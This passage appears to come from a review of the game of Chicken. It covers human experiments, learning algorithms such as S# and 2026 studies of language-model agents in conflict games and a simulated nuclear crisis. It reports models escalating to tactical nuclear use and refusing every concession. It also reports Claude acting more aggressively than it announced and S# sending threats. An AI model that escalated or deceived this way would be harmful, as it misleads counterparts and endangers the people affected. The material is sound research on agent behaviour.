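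At the start of each two-group period, the share of players going straight rose sharply before it fell. Some rise makes sense, because only half the players start by going straight, and going straight is the better choice until two thirds of opponents do so. But the jump was largest in later periods, when players had been through several splits. Oprea and colleagues suspect short-lived vendettas, in which players fight over roles that they later accept.

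### Standoffs in several stages

People may become more willing to crash as a conflict goes on. *The long road to nowhere*, from the University of Nottingham, describes an experiment in which 37% of players carried on instead of backing down in a single round of Chicken. The experiment also included a four-stage "escalation" game with the same final payoffs, in which the winner's advantage over the loser grew from stage to stage. In the last stage of that game, 79% carried on.

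Selection alone could produce the whole difference in these figures, even if the long standoff changed no one's mind. If a standoff ends as soon as someone backs down, the people who reach the last stage have already refused to yield three times, and so have their opponents. If 37% of people never back down, and everyone else has a 46% chance of doing so at each of the first three stages, the people who never back down would make up 79% of those left at the last stage. Frustration or a wish to recover earlier losses may also contribute.

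The distinction matters less to an agent deciding whether to escalate. Under either explanation, an opponent who has refused to yield three times is more likely to refuse again, so a policy based on people's first-round behavior will underestimate the risk of a crash.

### Which recommendations people follow

Duffy and Feltovich also tested whether people would obey signals like the private traffic lights described earlier. In another 20 rounds, a computer drew a pair of actions from a distribution that all players knew and privately recommended one action to each player. Each session used one of four distributions, three of which were correlated equilibria, so a player who expected the other to obey would do best by obeying too.

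| Recommended outcomes | Payoff if all obey | Recommendations followed | Crashes | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | – | – | 16% | 5.39 |
| "Nash": one player yields, chosen by a fair draw | 6.00 | 67% | 11% | 5.65 |
| "Good": each yields alone 1/3 of the time, both swerve 1/3 | 6.33 | 73% | 14% | 5.44 |
| "Bad": each yields alone 40% of the time, both go straight 20% | 4.80 | 54% | 19% | 5.18 |
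| "Very good": each yields alone 10% of the time, both swerve 80% | 6.80 | 60% | 17% | 5.35 |

Only the "very good" distribution is not an equilibrium, because a player told to swerve would gain on average by going straight. The 60% figure for this distribution does not show that people mostly obeyed the signal, because players who ignored it and played the mixed equilibrium would have matched it 58% of the time by chance. For the other three distributions, the rate of chance matches is between 48% and 53%.

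The distributions moved further apart as people gained experience. In the last five rounds, people followed 76% of the "good" recommendations and 70% of the "Nash" ones, but only 53% of the "bad" ones and 51% of the "very good" ones. They learned to disregard the "very good" plan, which would have given everyone the highest payoff, because each person had a reason to break it.

How much players gained by obeying a recommendation depended on how often their opponents obeyed theirs. With these payoffs, swerving is the better choice if the opponent goes straight more than 40% of the time. Under "Nash" recommendations, opponents went straight about 57% of the time when a player was told to swerve and about 22% of the time when a player was told to go straight. Obeying therefore gave a higher expected payoff, even though players ignored a third of recommendations. Under "very good" recommendations,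 opponents went straight about 41% of the time when a player was told to swerve and 39% when a player was told to go straight. Players lost almost nothing by ignoring these recommendations, because they were almost useless for predicting the opponent's move.

"Bad" recommendations had a similar problem. The "bad" distribution is as valid an equilibrium as the others. If everyone had obeyed, players told to go straight would have done best to do so, because only a third of their opponents would have gone straight too. But a moderate amount of disobedience raised that share to about 41%, which removed the advantage of going straight.

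The effects on earnings were small. "Good" recommendations should have paid more than "Nash" ones but paid less, though none of the payoff differences between the four kinds of recommendation was statistically significant. The "Nash" signal is simpler and gives each player a stronger incentive to obey. If the other player obeys, a player told to swerve loses 3 by going straight under "Nash" recommendations, but only 0.5 on average under "good" ones.

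In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2006) ran a similar experiment and found people reluctant to follow certain recommendations. According to Duffy and Feltovich, players in the main version followed recommendations about 80% of the time, and usually more often when their opponent was a computer program that always did. This suggests much of the disobedience comes from doubt about whether the other person will obey. Designers of artificial agents could reduce that doubt by letting others check that an agent will follow its recommendations.

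### People and algorithms with and without messages

Players who can talk may be able to arrange a bargain themselves, without the third party that signals need. Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Cooperating with machines*, using people and a learning algorithm called S++. It has a set of ready-made strategies, or "experts", which include making threats, guaranteeing the security level and learning a best response. It keeps an aspiration level, a running estimate of the average payoff it can achieve, and considers only experts that could earn at least that much. After following one expert for several rounds, it moves its aspiration level towards the payoff it received.

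In simulations of Chicken, two copies of S++ each first tried to bully the other, then switched to fair, cooperative experts when that failed. S++ learned to yield to the Bully strategy described earlier. Against one type of learner, it kept trying to bully the learner until the learner yielded.

A harsher crash should make this kind of learner compromise sooner. Suppose two copies play with the payoffs of Table A, and each starts with an aspiration level of 1 that moves 5% of the way towards the latest average payoff after each block of rounds. If both keep going straight, the level falls below 0 after one block at full stakes and after six at reduced stakes, and experts that aim for mutual swerving then become available. Unlike the results for naive learners and LOLA, these block counts stay the same if all the payoffs and the starting aspiration level are rescaled together. The shorter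 standoff would still do more damage, because one block at −100 per game is worse than six at −3.

S++ did much worse with people. In a first experiment with four repeated games, people paired with S++ reached the cooperative solution in fewer than 30% of rounds, and pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently. Crandall and colleagues define the cooperative solution as the Nash bargain described earlier. With payoffs like those in Table B, both players swerve, while in some other games they take turns.

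The researchers then developed S#, a version of the algorithm that can send messages from a fixed list before each round, such as proposals and threats. Because each expert follows a recognisable plan, S# can announce what it is about to do, and it can use the other player's proposals to choose among its experts. Without messages, S# is the same as S++.

In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a turn-taking game through a screen that hid whether their partner was a person. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. Two copies of S# cooperated about as often without messages as people did with them, and more often when they could also send messages. These results combine the three games, so they do not show how much messages helped in Chicken alone, where a player can also use one to announce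 that they will never swerve.

S# sent more threats and hateful messages than people did, and less praise, yet participants rated its intentions as no less clear than a person's. Human pairs cooperated less often than pairs of S# because many people stopped cooperating after they had started, which nearly always lowered their own payoffs, and because a sizeable share broke promises. S# usually did what it said. Crandall and colleagues estimate that human pairs would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# if people had matched S# in both respects.

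The later article *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* confirms that S# often fails to cooperate with people when it cannot send messages, although it does much better with copies of itself. The article also studies a block-sharing game in which players can choose a safe but wasteful fair division or a riskier, more efficient one. Players who cannot send messages therefore have to agree on how much risk to accept as well as on who gets what.

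People also judge how reliable a machine is. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* tested a model of people playing repeated Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma against computer agents in 16 conditions. The model needed a trust mechanism to explain their behavior. In an earlier test, the same model could also account for how learning in one of these games carries over to the other. A person who has just played against an exploitative program may therefore distrust the next one, even if its design is entirely different.

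### What carries over to artificial agents

The split between two groups should carry over most easily to artificial agents. Oprea and colleagues' players did not know they belonged to a group and saw neutral labels for the two actions, so the split did not depend on a shared idea of who ought to yield. Adapting to different opponents was enough to produce it, as it was for the simulated learners that settled into fixed roles. An artificial agent could likewise end up always yielding to another even though nobody designed it to.

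The effect of the stakes is harder to extend. In Duffy and Feltovich's game, a player at the mixed equilibrium meets an opponent who goes straight in about 8 of 20 rounds, which is enough to learn from. In full-stakes Chicken, the average would be 0.2 rounds in 20, and about 82% of players would never meet such an opponent. A player who never did, and who learned only from those rounds, would conclude that going straight is safe. People would presumably swerve out of caution, but an artificial agent without such caution would need far more games, or a reliable model of its opponent, to learn the right rate of going straight.

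Small payments also limit what the experiments can show. Duffy and Feltovich paid a dollar per point for two randomly chosen rounds, plus a fixed fee of five dollars. Crashing instead of yielding could cost a player three dollars in a paid round, but it never took away money the player already had. A penalty of −100 in a simulation is just as abstract, but a program that maximises its payoff will give it full weight, while a person may risk a few dollars because the gamble is interesting.

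The experiments also removed most of the shame of swerving alone by using neutral labels and, in Duffy and Feltovich's case, anonymous opponents. This makes the players more like programs that only maximize their payoffs, and less like political leaders who have to back down in public. Agents acting for such leaders might still have the leaders' problem if their designers include loss of face in the payoffs, which lowers S and brings the game closer to a Prisoner's Dilemma.

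Messages depend on shared conventions that two programs may lack. People understood S# because its designers wrote its messages in ordinary language, and two copies of S# also shared the code that turned a proposal into a plan. Agents from different developers could interpret the same words differently. For example, one might take an offer to "cooperate" to mean that both should swerve, while the other takes it to mean that they should take turns.

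## Language-model agents in Chicken games and simulated crises

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. A developer turns one into an agent by describing a situation and the available actions in a prompt, then reading an action from the model's reply. The simulated learners in earlier sections changed their strategies by adjusting numbers after each game. In most language-model agents, the weights, which are the numbers that determine the model's replies, stay fixed, and the agent adapts only because the next prompt contains a record of earlier moves.

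A language-model agent can respond to the penalty for crashing before its first crash, because the prompt states it. But the agent retains nothing after the conversation ends, so even if it crashes fifty times in one conversation, it will start the next with the same probability of going straight. Two agents that tend to crash will therefore keep crashing in every new conversation.

Two copies of a model with the same prompt also start with the same probability of going straight. Two naive learners that start this way keep equal probabilities, but language models can diverge because their replies are usually sampled at random. Once one copy has gone straight and the other has swerved, their prompts contain different histories and they may settle into different roles, which cannot happen in a single game.

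### Chicken with two crash costs

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, including ordinary Chicken and a version with a larger penalty for crashing. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds and listed all earlier moves and payoffs. Neutral letters stood for the two actions, so the models could not pick the option with the friendlier name.

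Sixteen of the models, mostly cheaper ones, played five times per pairing against each other, against copies of themselves and against fixed strategies. The other nine, which were more advanced, played only the fixed strategies, once each.

For Chicken, Affonso reports a risk-taking index, the share of rounds in which a model went straight. It was below 0.09 for 20 of the 25 models. The article describes the two versions of the game only in words and gives no separate rates or earnings for them, so it is unclear whether the models swerved more when the crash was worse, as the mixed equilibrium predicts. Other researchers could check this using the individual choices, which are in a public dataset.

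The index still allows a rough comparison with the equilibrium. Suppose it covers equally many rounds of each version. With crash costs of 3 and 100, a player following the mixed equilibrium would go straight in a third of the rounds in the milder version and 1% in the harsher one, for an index of 0.17. Most of the models were well below that. An equilibrium player's index could be below 0.09 only if the milder version's crash cost was more than about 5.6. Either the milder crash was fairly severe, or most of the models swerved more than equilibrium players would.

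Whether such a rate is cautious depends on how much a crash reduces the payoff. Two players who each go straight in 9% of games, independently, crash about once in 123 games. With reduced stakes, these crashes lower each player's average payoff by 0.02, compared with 0.33 at the mixed equilibrium. With full stakes, they lower it by 0.81, compared with 0.01. A model with a fixed rate of 9% would therefore be very careful with reduced stakes and reckless with full stakes, so the separate rates matter more than the index.

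A player who rarely goes straight also gives opponents an incentive to bully it. In reduced-stakes Chicken, an opponent facing a player who goes straight 9% of the time averages 0.64 per game by always going straight and −0.09 by always swerving.

### The same models in the Prisoner's Dilemma

The models differed much more in ten games of cooperation, four of which were versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The share of cooperative choices ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Seventeen models cooperated less than half the time. Only five of the 25 had a risk-taking index of 0.09 or more, so at least twelve models usually didn't cooperate in those games but swerved in more than nine out of ten rounds of Chicken.

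One reason for the difference is that confessing always gives a player the better payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while going straight in Chicken does so only if the other player swerves. A model that refuses to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore still swerve in Chicken, so a developer can't infer its behaviour in Chicken from a test of cooperation.

Affonso also measured how the models responded to the opponent's last move in the cooperation games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after the opponent had not. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 83.6% and 0.3%. Affonso compares Claude's pattern to tit-for-tat and Gemini's to a permanent grudge.

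These habits would have different effects in Chicken. Suppose two players who copy each other's last move are both swerving, and one goes straight by mistake. In the next round the other goes straight while the first swerves, and they keep alternating without crashing. In Table A this leaves their average payoffs unchanged. If both hold permanent grudges instead, the other player responds to the mistake by going straight in every later round. The player who made the mistake soon retaliates in the same way, and they crash in every round after that. Affonso reports these response rates only for the cooperation games, so it is unclear whether the models would retaliate in Chicken, where retaliation is much more harmful.

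### Ten open-weight models in a single game

Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with publicly available weights in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*. Each pair of models played 300 separate games of Chicken, with no record of earlier games in the prompt. A model's score is its average payoff against the other models, rescaled so that 0 is the worst possible payoff (crashing) and 100 is the best (going straight while the opponent swerves).

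| Model | Chicken score |
|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 87.3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 86.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 84.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 83.7 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 24B | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 |

The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights. Size does not explain the ranking, since IBM's three Granite models take the top two places and the last. The smallest and largest Granite models never went straight, while the mid-sized one did so in 96% of games.

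The score measures earnings against this group of opponents, so a high score does not mean that a model plays well against everyone. Granite 8B scored 100 when it won and 0 when it crashed, and it almost never swerved. Its average of 69.6 implies that it crashed in about three games out of ten and won nearly all the rest. Llama 3.3 70B has almost the same score, so it probably went straight in most games too.

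The scores also give an idea of how severe the crash was, if the payoffs have the shape of Table A. Granite 3B always swerved, so its score of 87.5 must lie between the rescaled payoffs for swerving alone and for both swerving. These are

100(c − 1)/(c + 1) and 100c/(c + 1),

which puts c between 7 and 15. With c = 10, the two payoffs are 81.8 and 90.9, and Granite 3B's opponents must have gone straight in about 37% of games. At the mixed equilibrium they would have done so in 10%.

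The ten models have an average score of 80. If c = 10, this corresponds to an average payoff of −1.2, and so to a crash in 12% of games, compared with 1% at the mixed equilibrium. The crash rate would be about 9% if c = 7 and about 15% if c = 15. In all three cases, the models as a group crashed several times as often as equilibrium players would have.

This seems to conflict with Affonso's result that most models rarely go straight. The two studies tested mostly different models, and Affonso's models usually played several rounds with a record of earlier rounds. Llama 3.3 70B, which was in both studies, may have been one of Affonso's five exceptions, or it may behave differently when it plays only once.

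### Choosing a model as a game of Chicken

Granite 3B did best because many of its opponents went straight too often. If the others had all swerved, Granite 8B would have won 96% of its games and come first. Mammadli and colleagues warn that scores from different groups of opponents are not comparable. DUOS's rank in its tournament similarly depended on how many entrants were stubborn.

They describe choosing a model as choosing a strategy, and the Granite models are a clear example. Suppose two deployers each choose between the 3B and 8B versions for a game with the payoffs of Table A and c = 10. The table gives the first deployer's average payoff.

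| | Other deployer chooses 3B | Other deployer chooses 8B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses 3B** | 0 | −0.96 |
| **Chooses 8B** | 0.96 | −9.2 |

The deployers are also playing Chicken when they choose a model, as they were when they chose between learning methods, but here they may not know it. A deployer could easily switch from the 3B to the 8B version because it is larger, and end up with an agent that almost never yields.

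Mammadli and colleagues also tested programs that choose a model for each round and learn from the payoffs. The most successful program picks each model with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. Against fixed opponents, it did better than the other selection programs in all five games on a measure that weights payoff and running cost equally, but it still did worse than the best single model.

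A selection program of this kind can learn even though the models' weights are fixed. It should learn to use a model like Granite 8B against an opponent that always swerves, and a model like Granite 3B against one that never swerves. If two deployers used such programs, each would be adapting to an opponent that is also adapting, much as two Q-learners do.

The researchers found that comparisons between models became stable only after about 150 repetitions per pairing, whereas about five are often enough for question-answering tests. Affonso's study used one to five repetitions per pairing, though each had several rounds, so the small differences it found between individual models are unreliable.

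### An attack-or-wait game

A third experiment varied the conditions of the conflict instead of the models. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model choose in each period between attacking and doing nothing. The game ended at the first attack or after ten periods, but the prompt did not mention the ten-period limit. Chupilkin changed one condition at a time by adding a third player, stating that there would be exactly ten periods, or letting the players send public messages. Four models each played 20 games under each of the four conditions, including the original setup, for 320 games in total.

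The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, not Chicken. The prompt ranked attacking alone as the best outcome, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack and, last, doing nothing while the other player attacks. In Chicken, the last two are in the opposite order, so mutual attack is the worst outcome.

The table shows the percentage of games that ended in an attack. The last row gives the percentage in which two or more players attacked at once, which would be a crash in Chicken.

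| | Two players | Third player | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| **All models** | **65** | **81** | **100** | **43** |
| **Simultaneous attacks** | **34** | **64** | **65** | **9** |

Of the 52 basic games that ended in an attack, 51 ended in the first period. The models had no experience of each other at that point, so their responses to the prompt decided these games, without any learning.

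Adding a third player raised the share of games with an attack by 16.3 percentage points. Part of this increase would have happened even if no player had become more aggressive, because three players have more chances to start a war than two. In the basic game, 95% of GPT-5's games ended in an attack, so if the two copies acted independently, each attacked about 78% of the time. The same calculation for all four models predicts about 26 simultaneous attacks, and there were 27, so the assumption of independence fits well.

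If a third player attacked at the same rate as the other two, 71% of games would end in an attack, so the larger number of players accounts for about 6 of the 16 points. Most of the rest comes from Claude Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic game but attacked in 30% of its three-player games.

### Would the results carry over to Chicken?

In Chupilkin's game, stating the number of periods led to an attack in all 80 games, and in 60 of them it came in the first period. The models' explanations often used the standard argument, backward induction. Attacking is better in the last period whatever the other player does, so nobody can reward restraint in the period before, and the same reasoning works back to the first period.

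This argument fails in Chicken because going straight is not always better in the last game. Suppose two players know that they will play Table A ten times. They could both swerve in the first eight games and then let each player win one of the last two. A player who goes straight too early must then swerve alone in every remaining game. A player who goes straight in the eighth game, for example, gains 1 and then loses 1 in each of the last two games, so neither has a reason to break the agreement, even though both know when the games will end. Chupilkin's players could not use this plan because an attack ended their game, which ruled out both punishment and turn-taking.

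The models' reasons for attacking at the start would also favor swerving in Chicken. GPT-5 wrote in one game that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff". In Chicken, only swerving guarantees this, so a model following the same cautious rule would swerve.

Messages reduced the share of games with an attack by 22.5 percentage points. The whole reduction came from simultaneous attacks, which fell from 27 of the 80 basic games to 7 of the 80 games with messages. One-sided attacks barely changed, going from 25 to 27. If messages worked the same way in Chicken, they would mainly prevent crashes, as we would expect if players use them to settle who yields.

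The content of the messages might have a different effect in Chicken, however. In one of its games, GPT-5 proposed that a player who wanted to attack should announce it one round ahead, so that nobody need fear a surprise. In Chicken, a player can make the other swerve by announcing that it will go straight. Both players would therefore want to announce first, and the rule would let them threaten each other.

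### A simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let models choose from many more than two actions. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. Nine games had no stated deadline and could last up to 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline.

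In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and then simultaneously chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps that Payne adapted from the strategist Herman Kahn. Payne gave each step a value, from −95 for complete surrender through 0 for a return to the starting position to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the steps.

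| Step reached | Games in which at least one side reached it | Games in which both did |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling (125) | 21 | 20 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons (450) | 20 | 12 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack (850) | 16 | 2 |

The figures of 12 and 2 follow from Payne's totals for each model and for all games. Both sides therefore used tactical nuclear weapons in more than half the games, but they rarely both escalated as far as threatening each other's homeland. In most games, one side escalated further than the other and won.

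In 329 turns, no model chose any of the ladder's eight steps with negative values, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. The models did sometimes become less aggressive. The opponent moved to a lower step 25% of the time after a player took an action at the nuclear level, and 18% of the time after a player used tactical weapons. The models therefore swerved in a minority of cases if swerving means becoming less aggressive, but never if it means giving the other side what it wants.

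### Why climbing paid

The rules made yielding less attractive than it is in Chicken. Each turn, the player who took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. When both players escalated equally, both lost forces, but the balance of territory generally stayed the same. So on most of the escalation ladder, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, escalating together hurt a player's chances of winning less than yielding while the other escalated.

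Only the highest level of escalation resembled the crash in Chicken, because the game ended in mutual destruction if both players chose all-out war in the same turn. The rules did not specify how much worse mutual destruction was than defeat, so each model had to judge this for itself. A model that treats all losses as equally bad has little reason to stop escalating.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and the median of its highest step per game was 175. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and the median was 900. The one-shot game may help explain this difference. As a deadline approaches, a player who is behind can expect to lose by holding back, so S falls towards P and the probability of going straight at the mixed equilibrium rises towards 1. Payne cautions that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other details of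 those scenarios may have contributed.

The models chose their actions at the same time, saw each other's announcements only in the following turn, and could act differently from what they had announced, so the announcements did not work as a Stackelberg leader's commitment would. On the lowest steps of the ladder, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, its actions were more aggressive than its announcements 70% of the time.

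In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would show restraint and usually did, and opponents took advantage. Other models then relied on that reputation in games with a deadline. In one such game, Claude had a commanding lead on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear attack and won. An agent's record of yielding is therefore a poor guide to what it will do once yielding means certain defeat.

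### Accidents on the ladder

Payne also built in accidents. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three steps further than the player had chosen, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. This resembles the uncontrolled risk in Schelling's account of brinkmanship.

Players reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and an accident escalated it to all-out war. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, which it described as strictly limited to military targets.

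A small risk of accident in each turn adds up quickly. A player who takes ten actions at the nuclear level has a 40% chance of at least one accident if the risk per action is 5%, and an 80% chance if it is 15%. The models could therefore stop below the top step in every turn and still face a serious danger of reaching it by accident. In Schelling's terms, a prudent leader would consider the number of turns as well as the risk in each.

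### How much of the escalation came from the prompts?

The crisis prompts gave the players further reasons to hold firm. They described one leader as afraid of looking weak and the other as a gambler who had staked his reputation on challenging his rival. In one group of scenarios, they also included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. In Chicken, such descriptions lower S, the payoff for swerving alone, which makes going straight more attractive.

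Payne replies that the models behaved very differently from each other in the same roles. In a game between two copies of GPT-5.2, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, while two copies of Claude moved to the nuclear level in the fourth turn and finished their game in seven. These differences must come partly from the models, although there was only one game of each kind and the two games used different scenarios. But they don't show how much any of the models would have escalated given a neutral description of the leaders. Repeating the games without any loss of face for backing down would help separate the influence of the models from that of the description.

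Chupilkin's experiment shows how much one piece of information in a prompt can matter. Every game had a limit of ten periods, but Claude Sonnet's two-player games all ended in an attack when the prompt stated that number, and none did when it left the number of periods open. The number of periods is relevant to the game, so this result does not show a model responding to an irrelevant change of wording. Chupilkin did not test other wordings of the same game. Affonso planned to vary the cover story and the stated goals but did not do so on a large scale.

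### Known games and imaginary stakes

Language models' training data probably includes a great deal about Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and their replies sometimes repeat textbook arguments. In Chupilkin's game, for example, Gemini wrote that it would use backward induction and then worked back from the tenth period to the first. Replacing the action names with neutral letters, as Affonso did, leaves the payoffs visible, and a model may still recognise them. A model may therefore do well in a familiar game by reproducing the usual answer, and might not work out the right one in an unfamiliar conflict.

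It would be useful to vary the crash cost over many values. A model that has only learned that swerving is the safe choice should go straight about equally often at every value, while one that works out the mixed equilibrium should go straight with probability 1/c. Affonso's two versions are a start, but a proper test would need more values and enough repetitions to measure rates as low as 1%. In 300 games, a model that went straight 1% of the time would do so about three times, and one in twenty such models would never do so.

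The models had nothing real at stake in any of these experiments. A payoff of −100 changes a simulated learner's strategy, and a lost dollar leaves a person slightly poorer, but a language model with fixed weights only receives a number in its prompt. This is a weaker objection for artificial agents than it would be for people, because an agent that negotiates for a company also responds to a description of losses it does not bear. It is harder to know whether a model would behave the same way if the prompt looked like ordinary work instead of a game or a war story.

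Results for one model may also not hold for its successor. In Affonso's cooperation games, the rate of cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A company that made either switch could unintentionally change how its agent behaves in a conflict. If the rate of going straight in Chicken varies as much between versions as it does between the three Granite models, each new version would need its own test.

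All four studies are experiments, and none observed agents working for real users in a conflict where each side wanted the other to give way. Evidence of such conflicts would have to come from records of agents that negotiate or compete for a shared resource, and would need to show what each agent stood to lose if neither yielded. Without that information, an observer could not tell whether the conflict was Chicken or a Prisoner's Dilemma, and so could not tell whether an agent that refused to yield had made a mistake.
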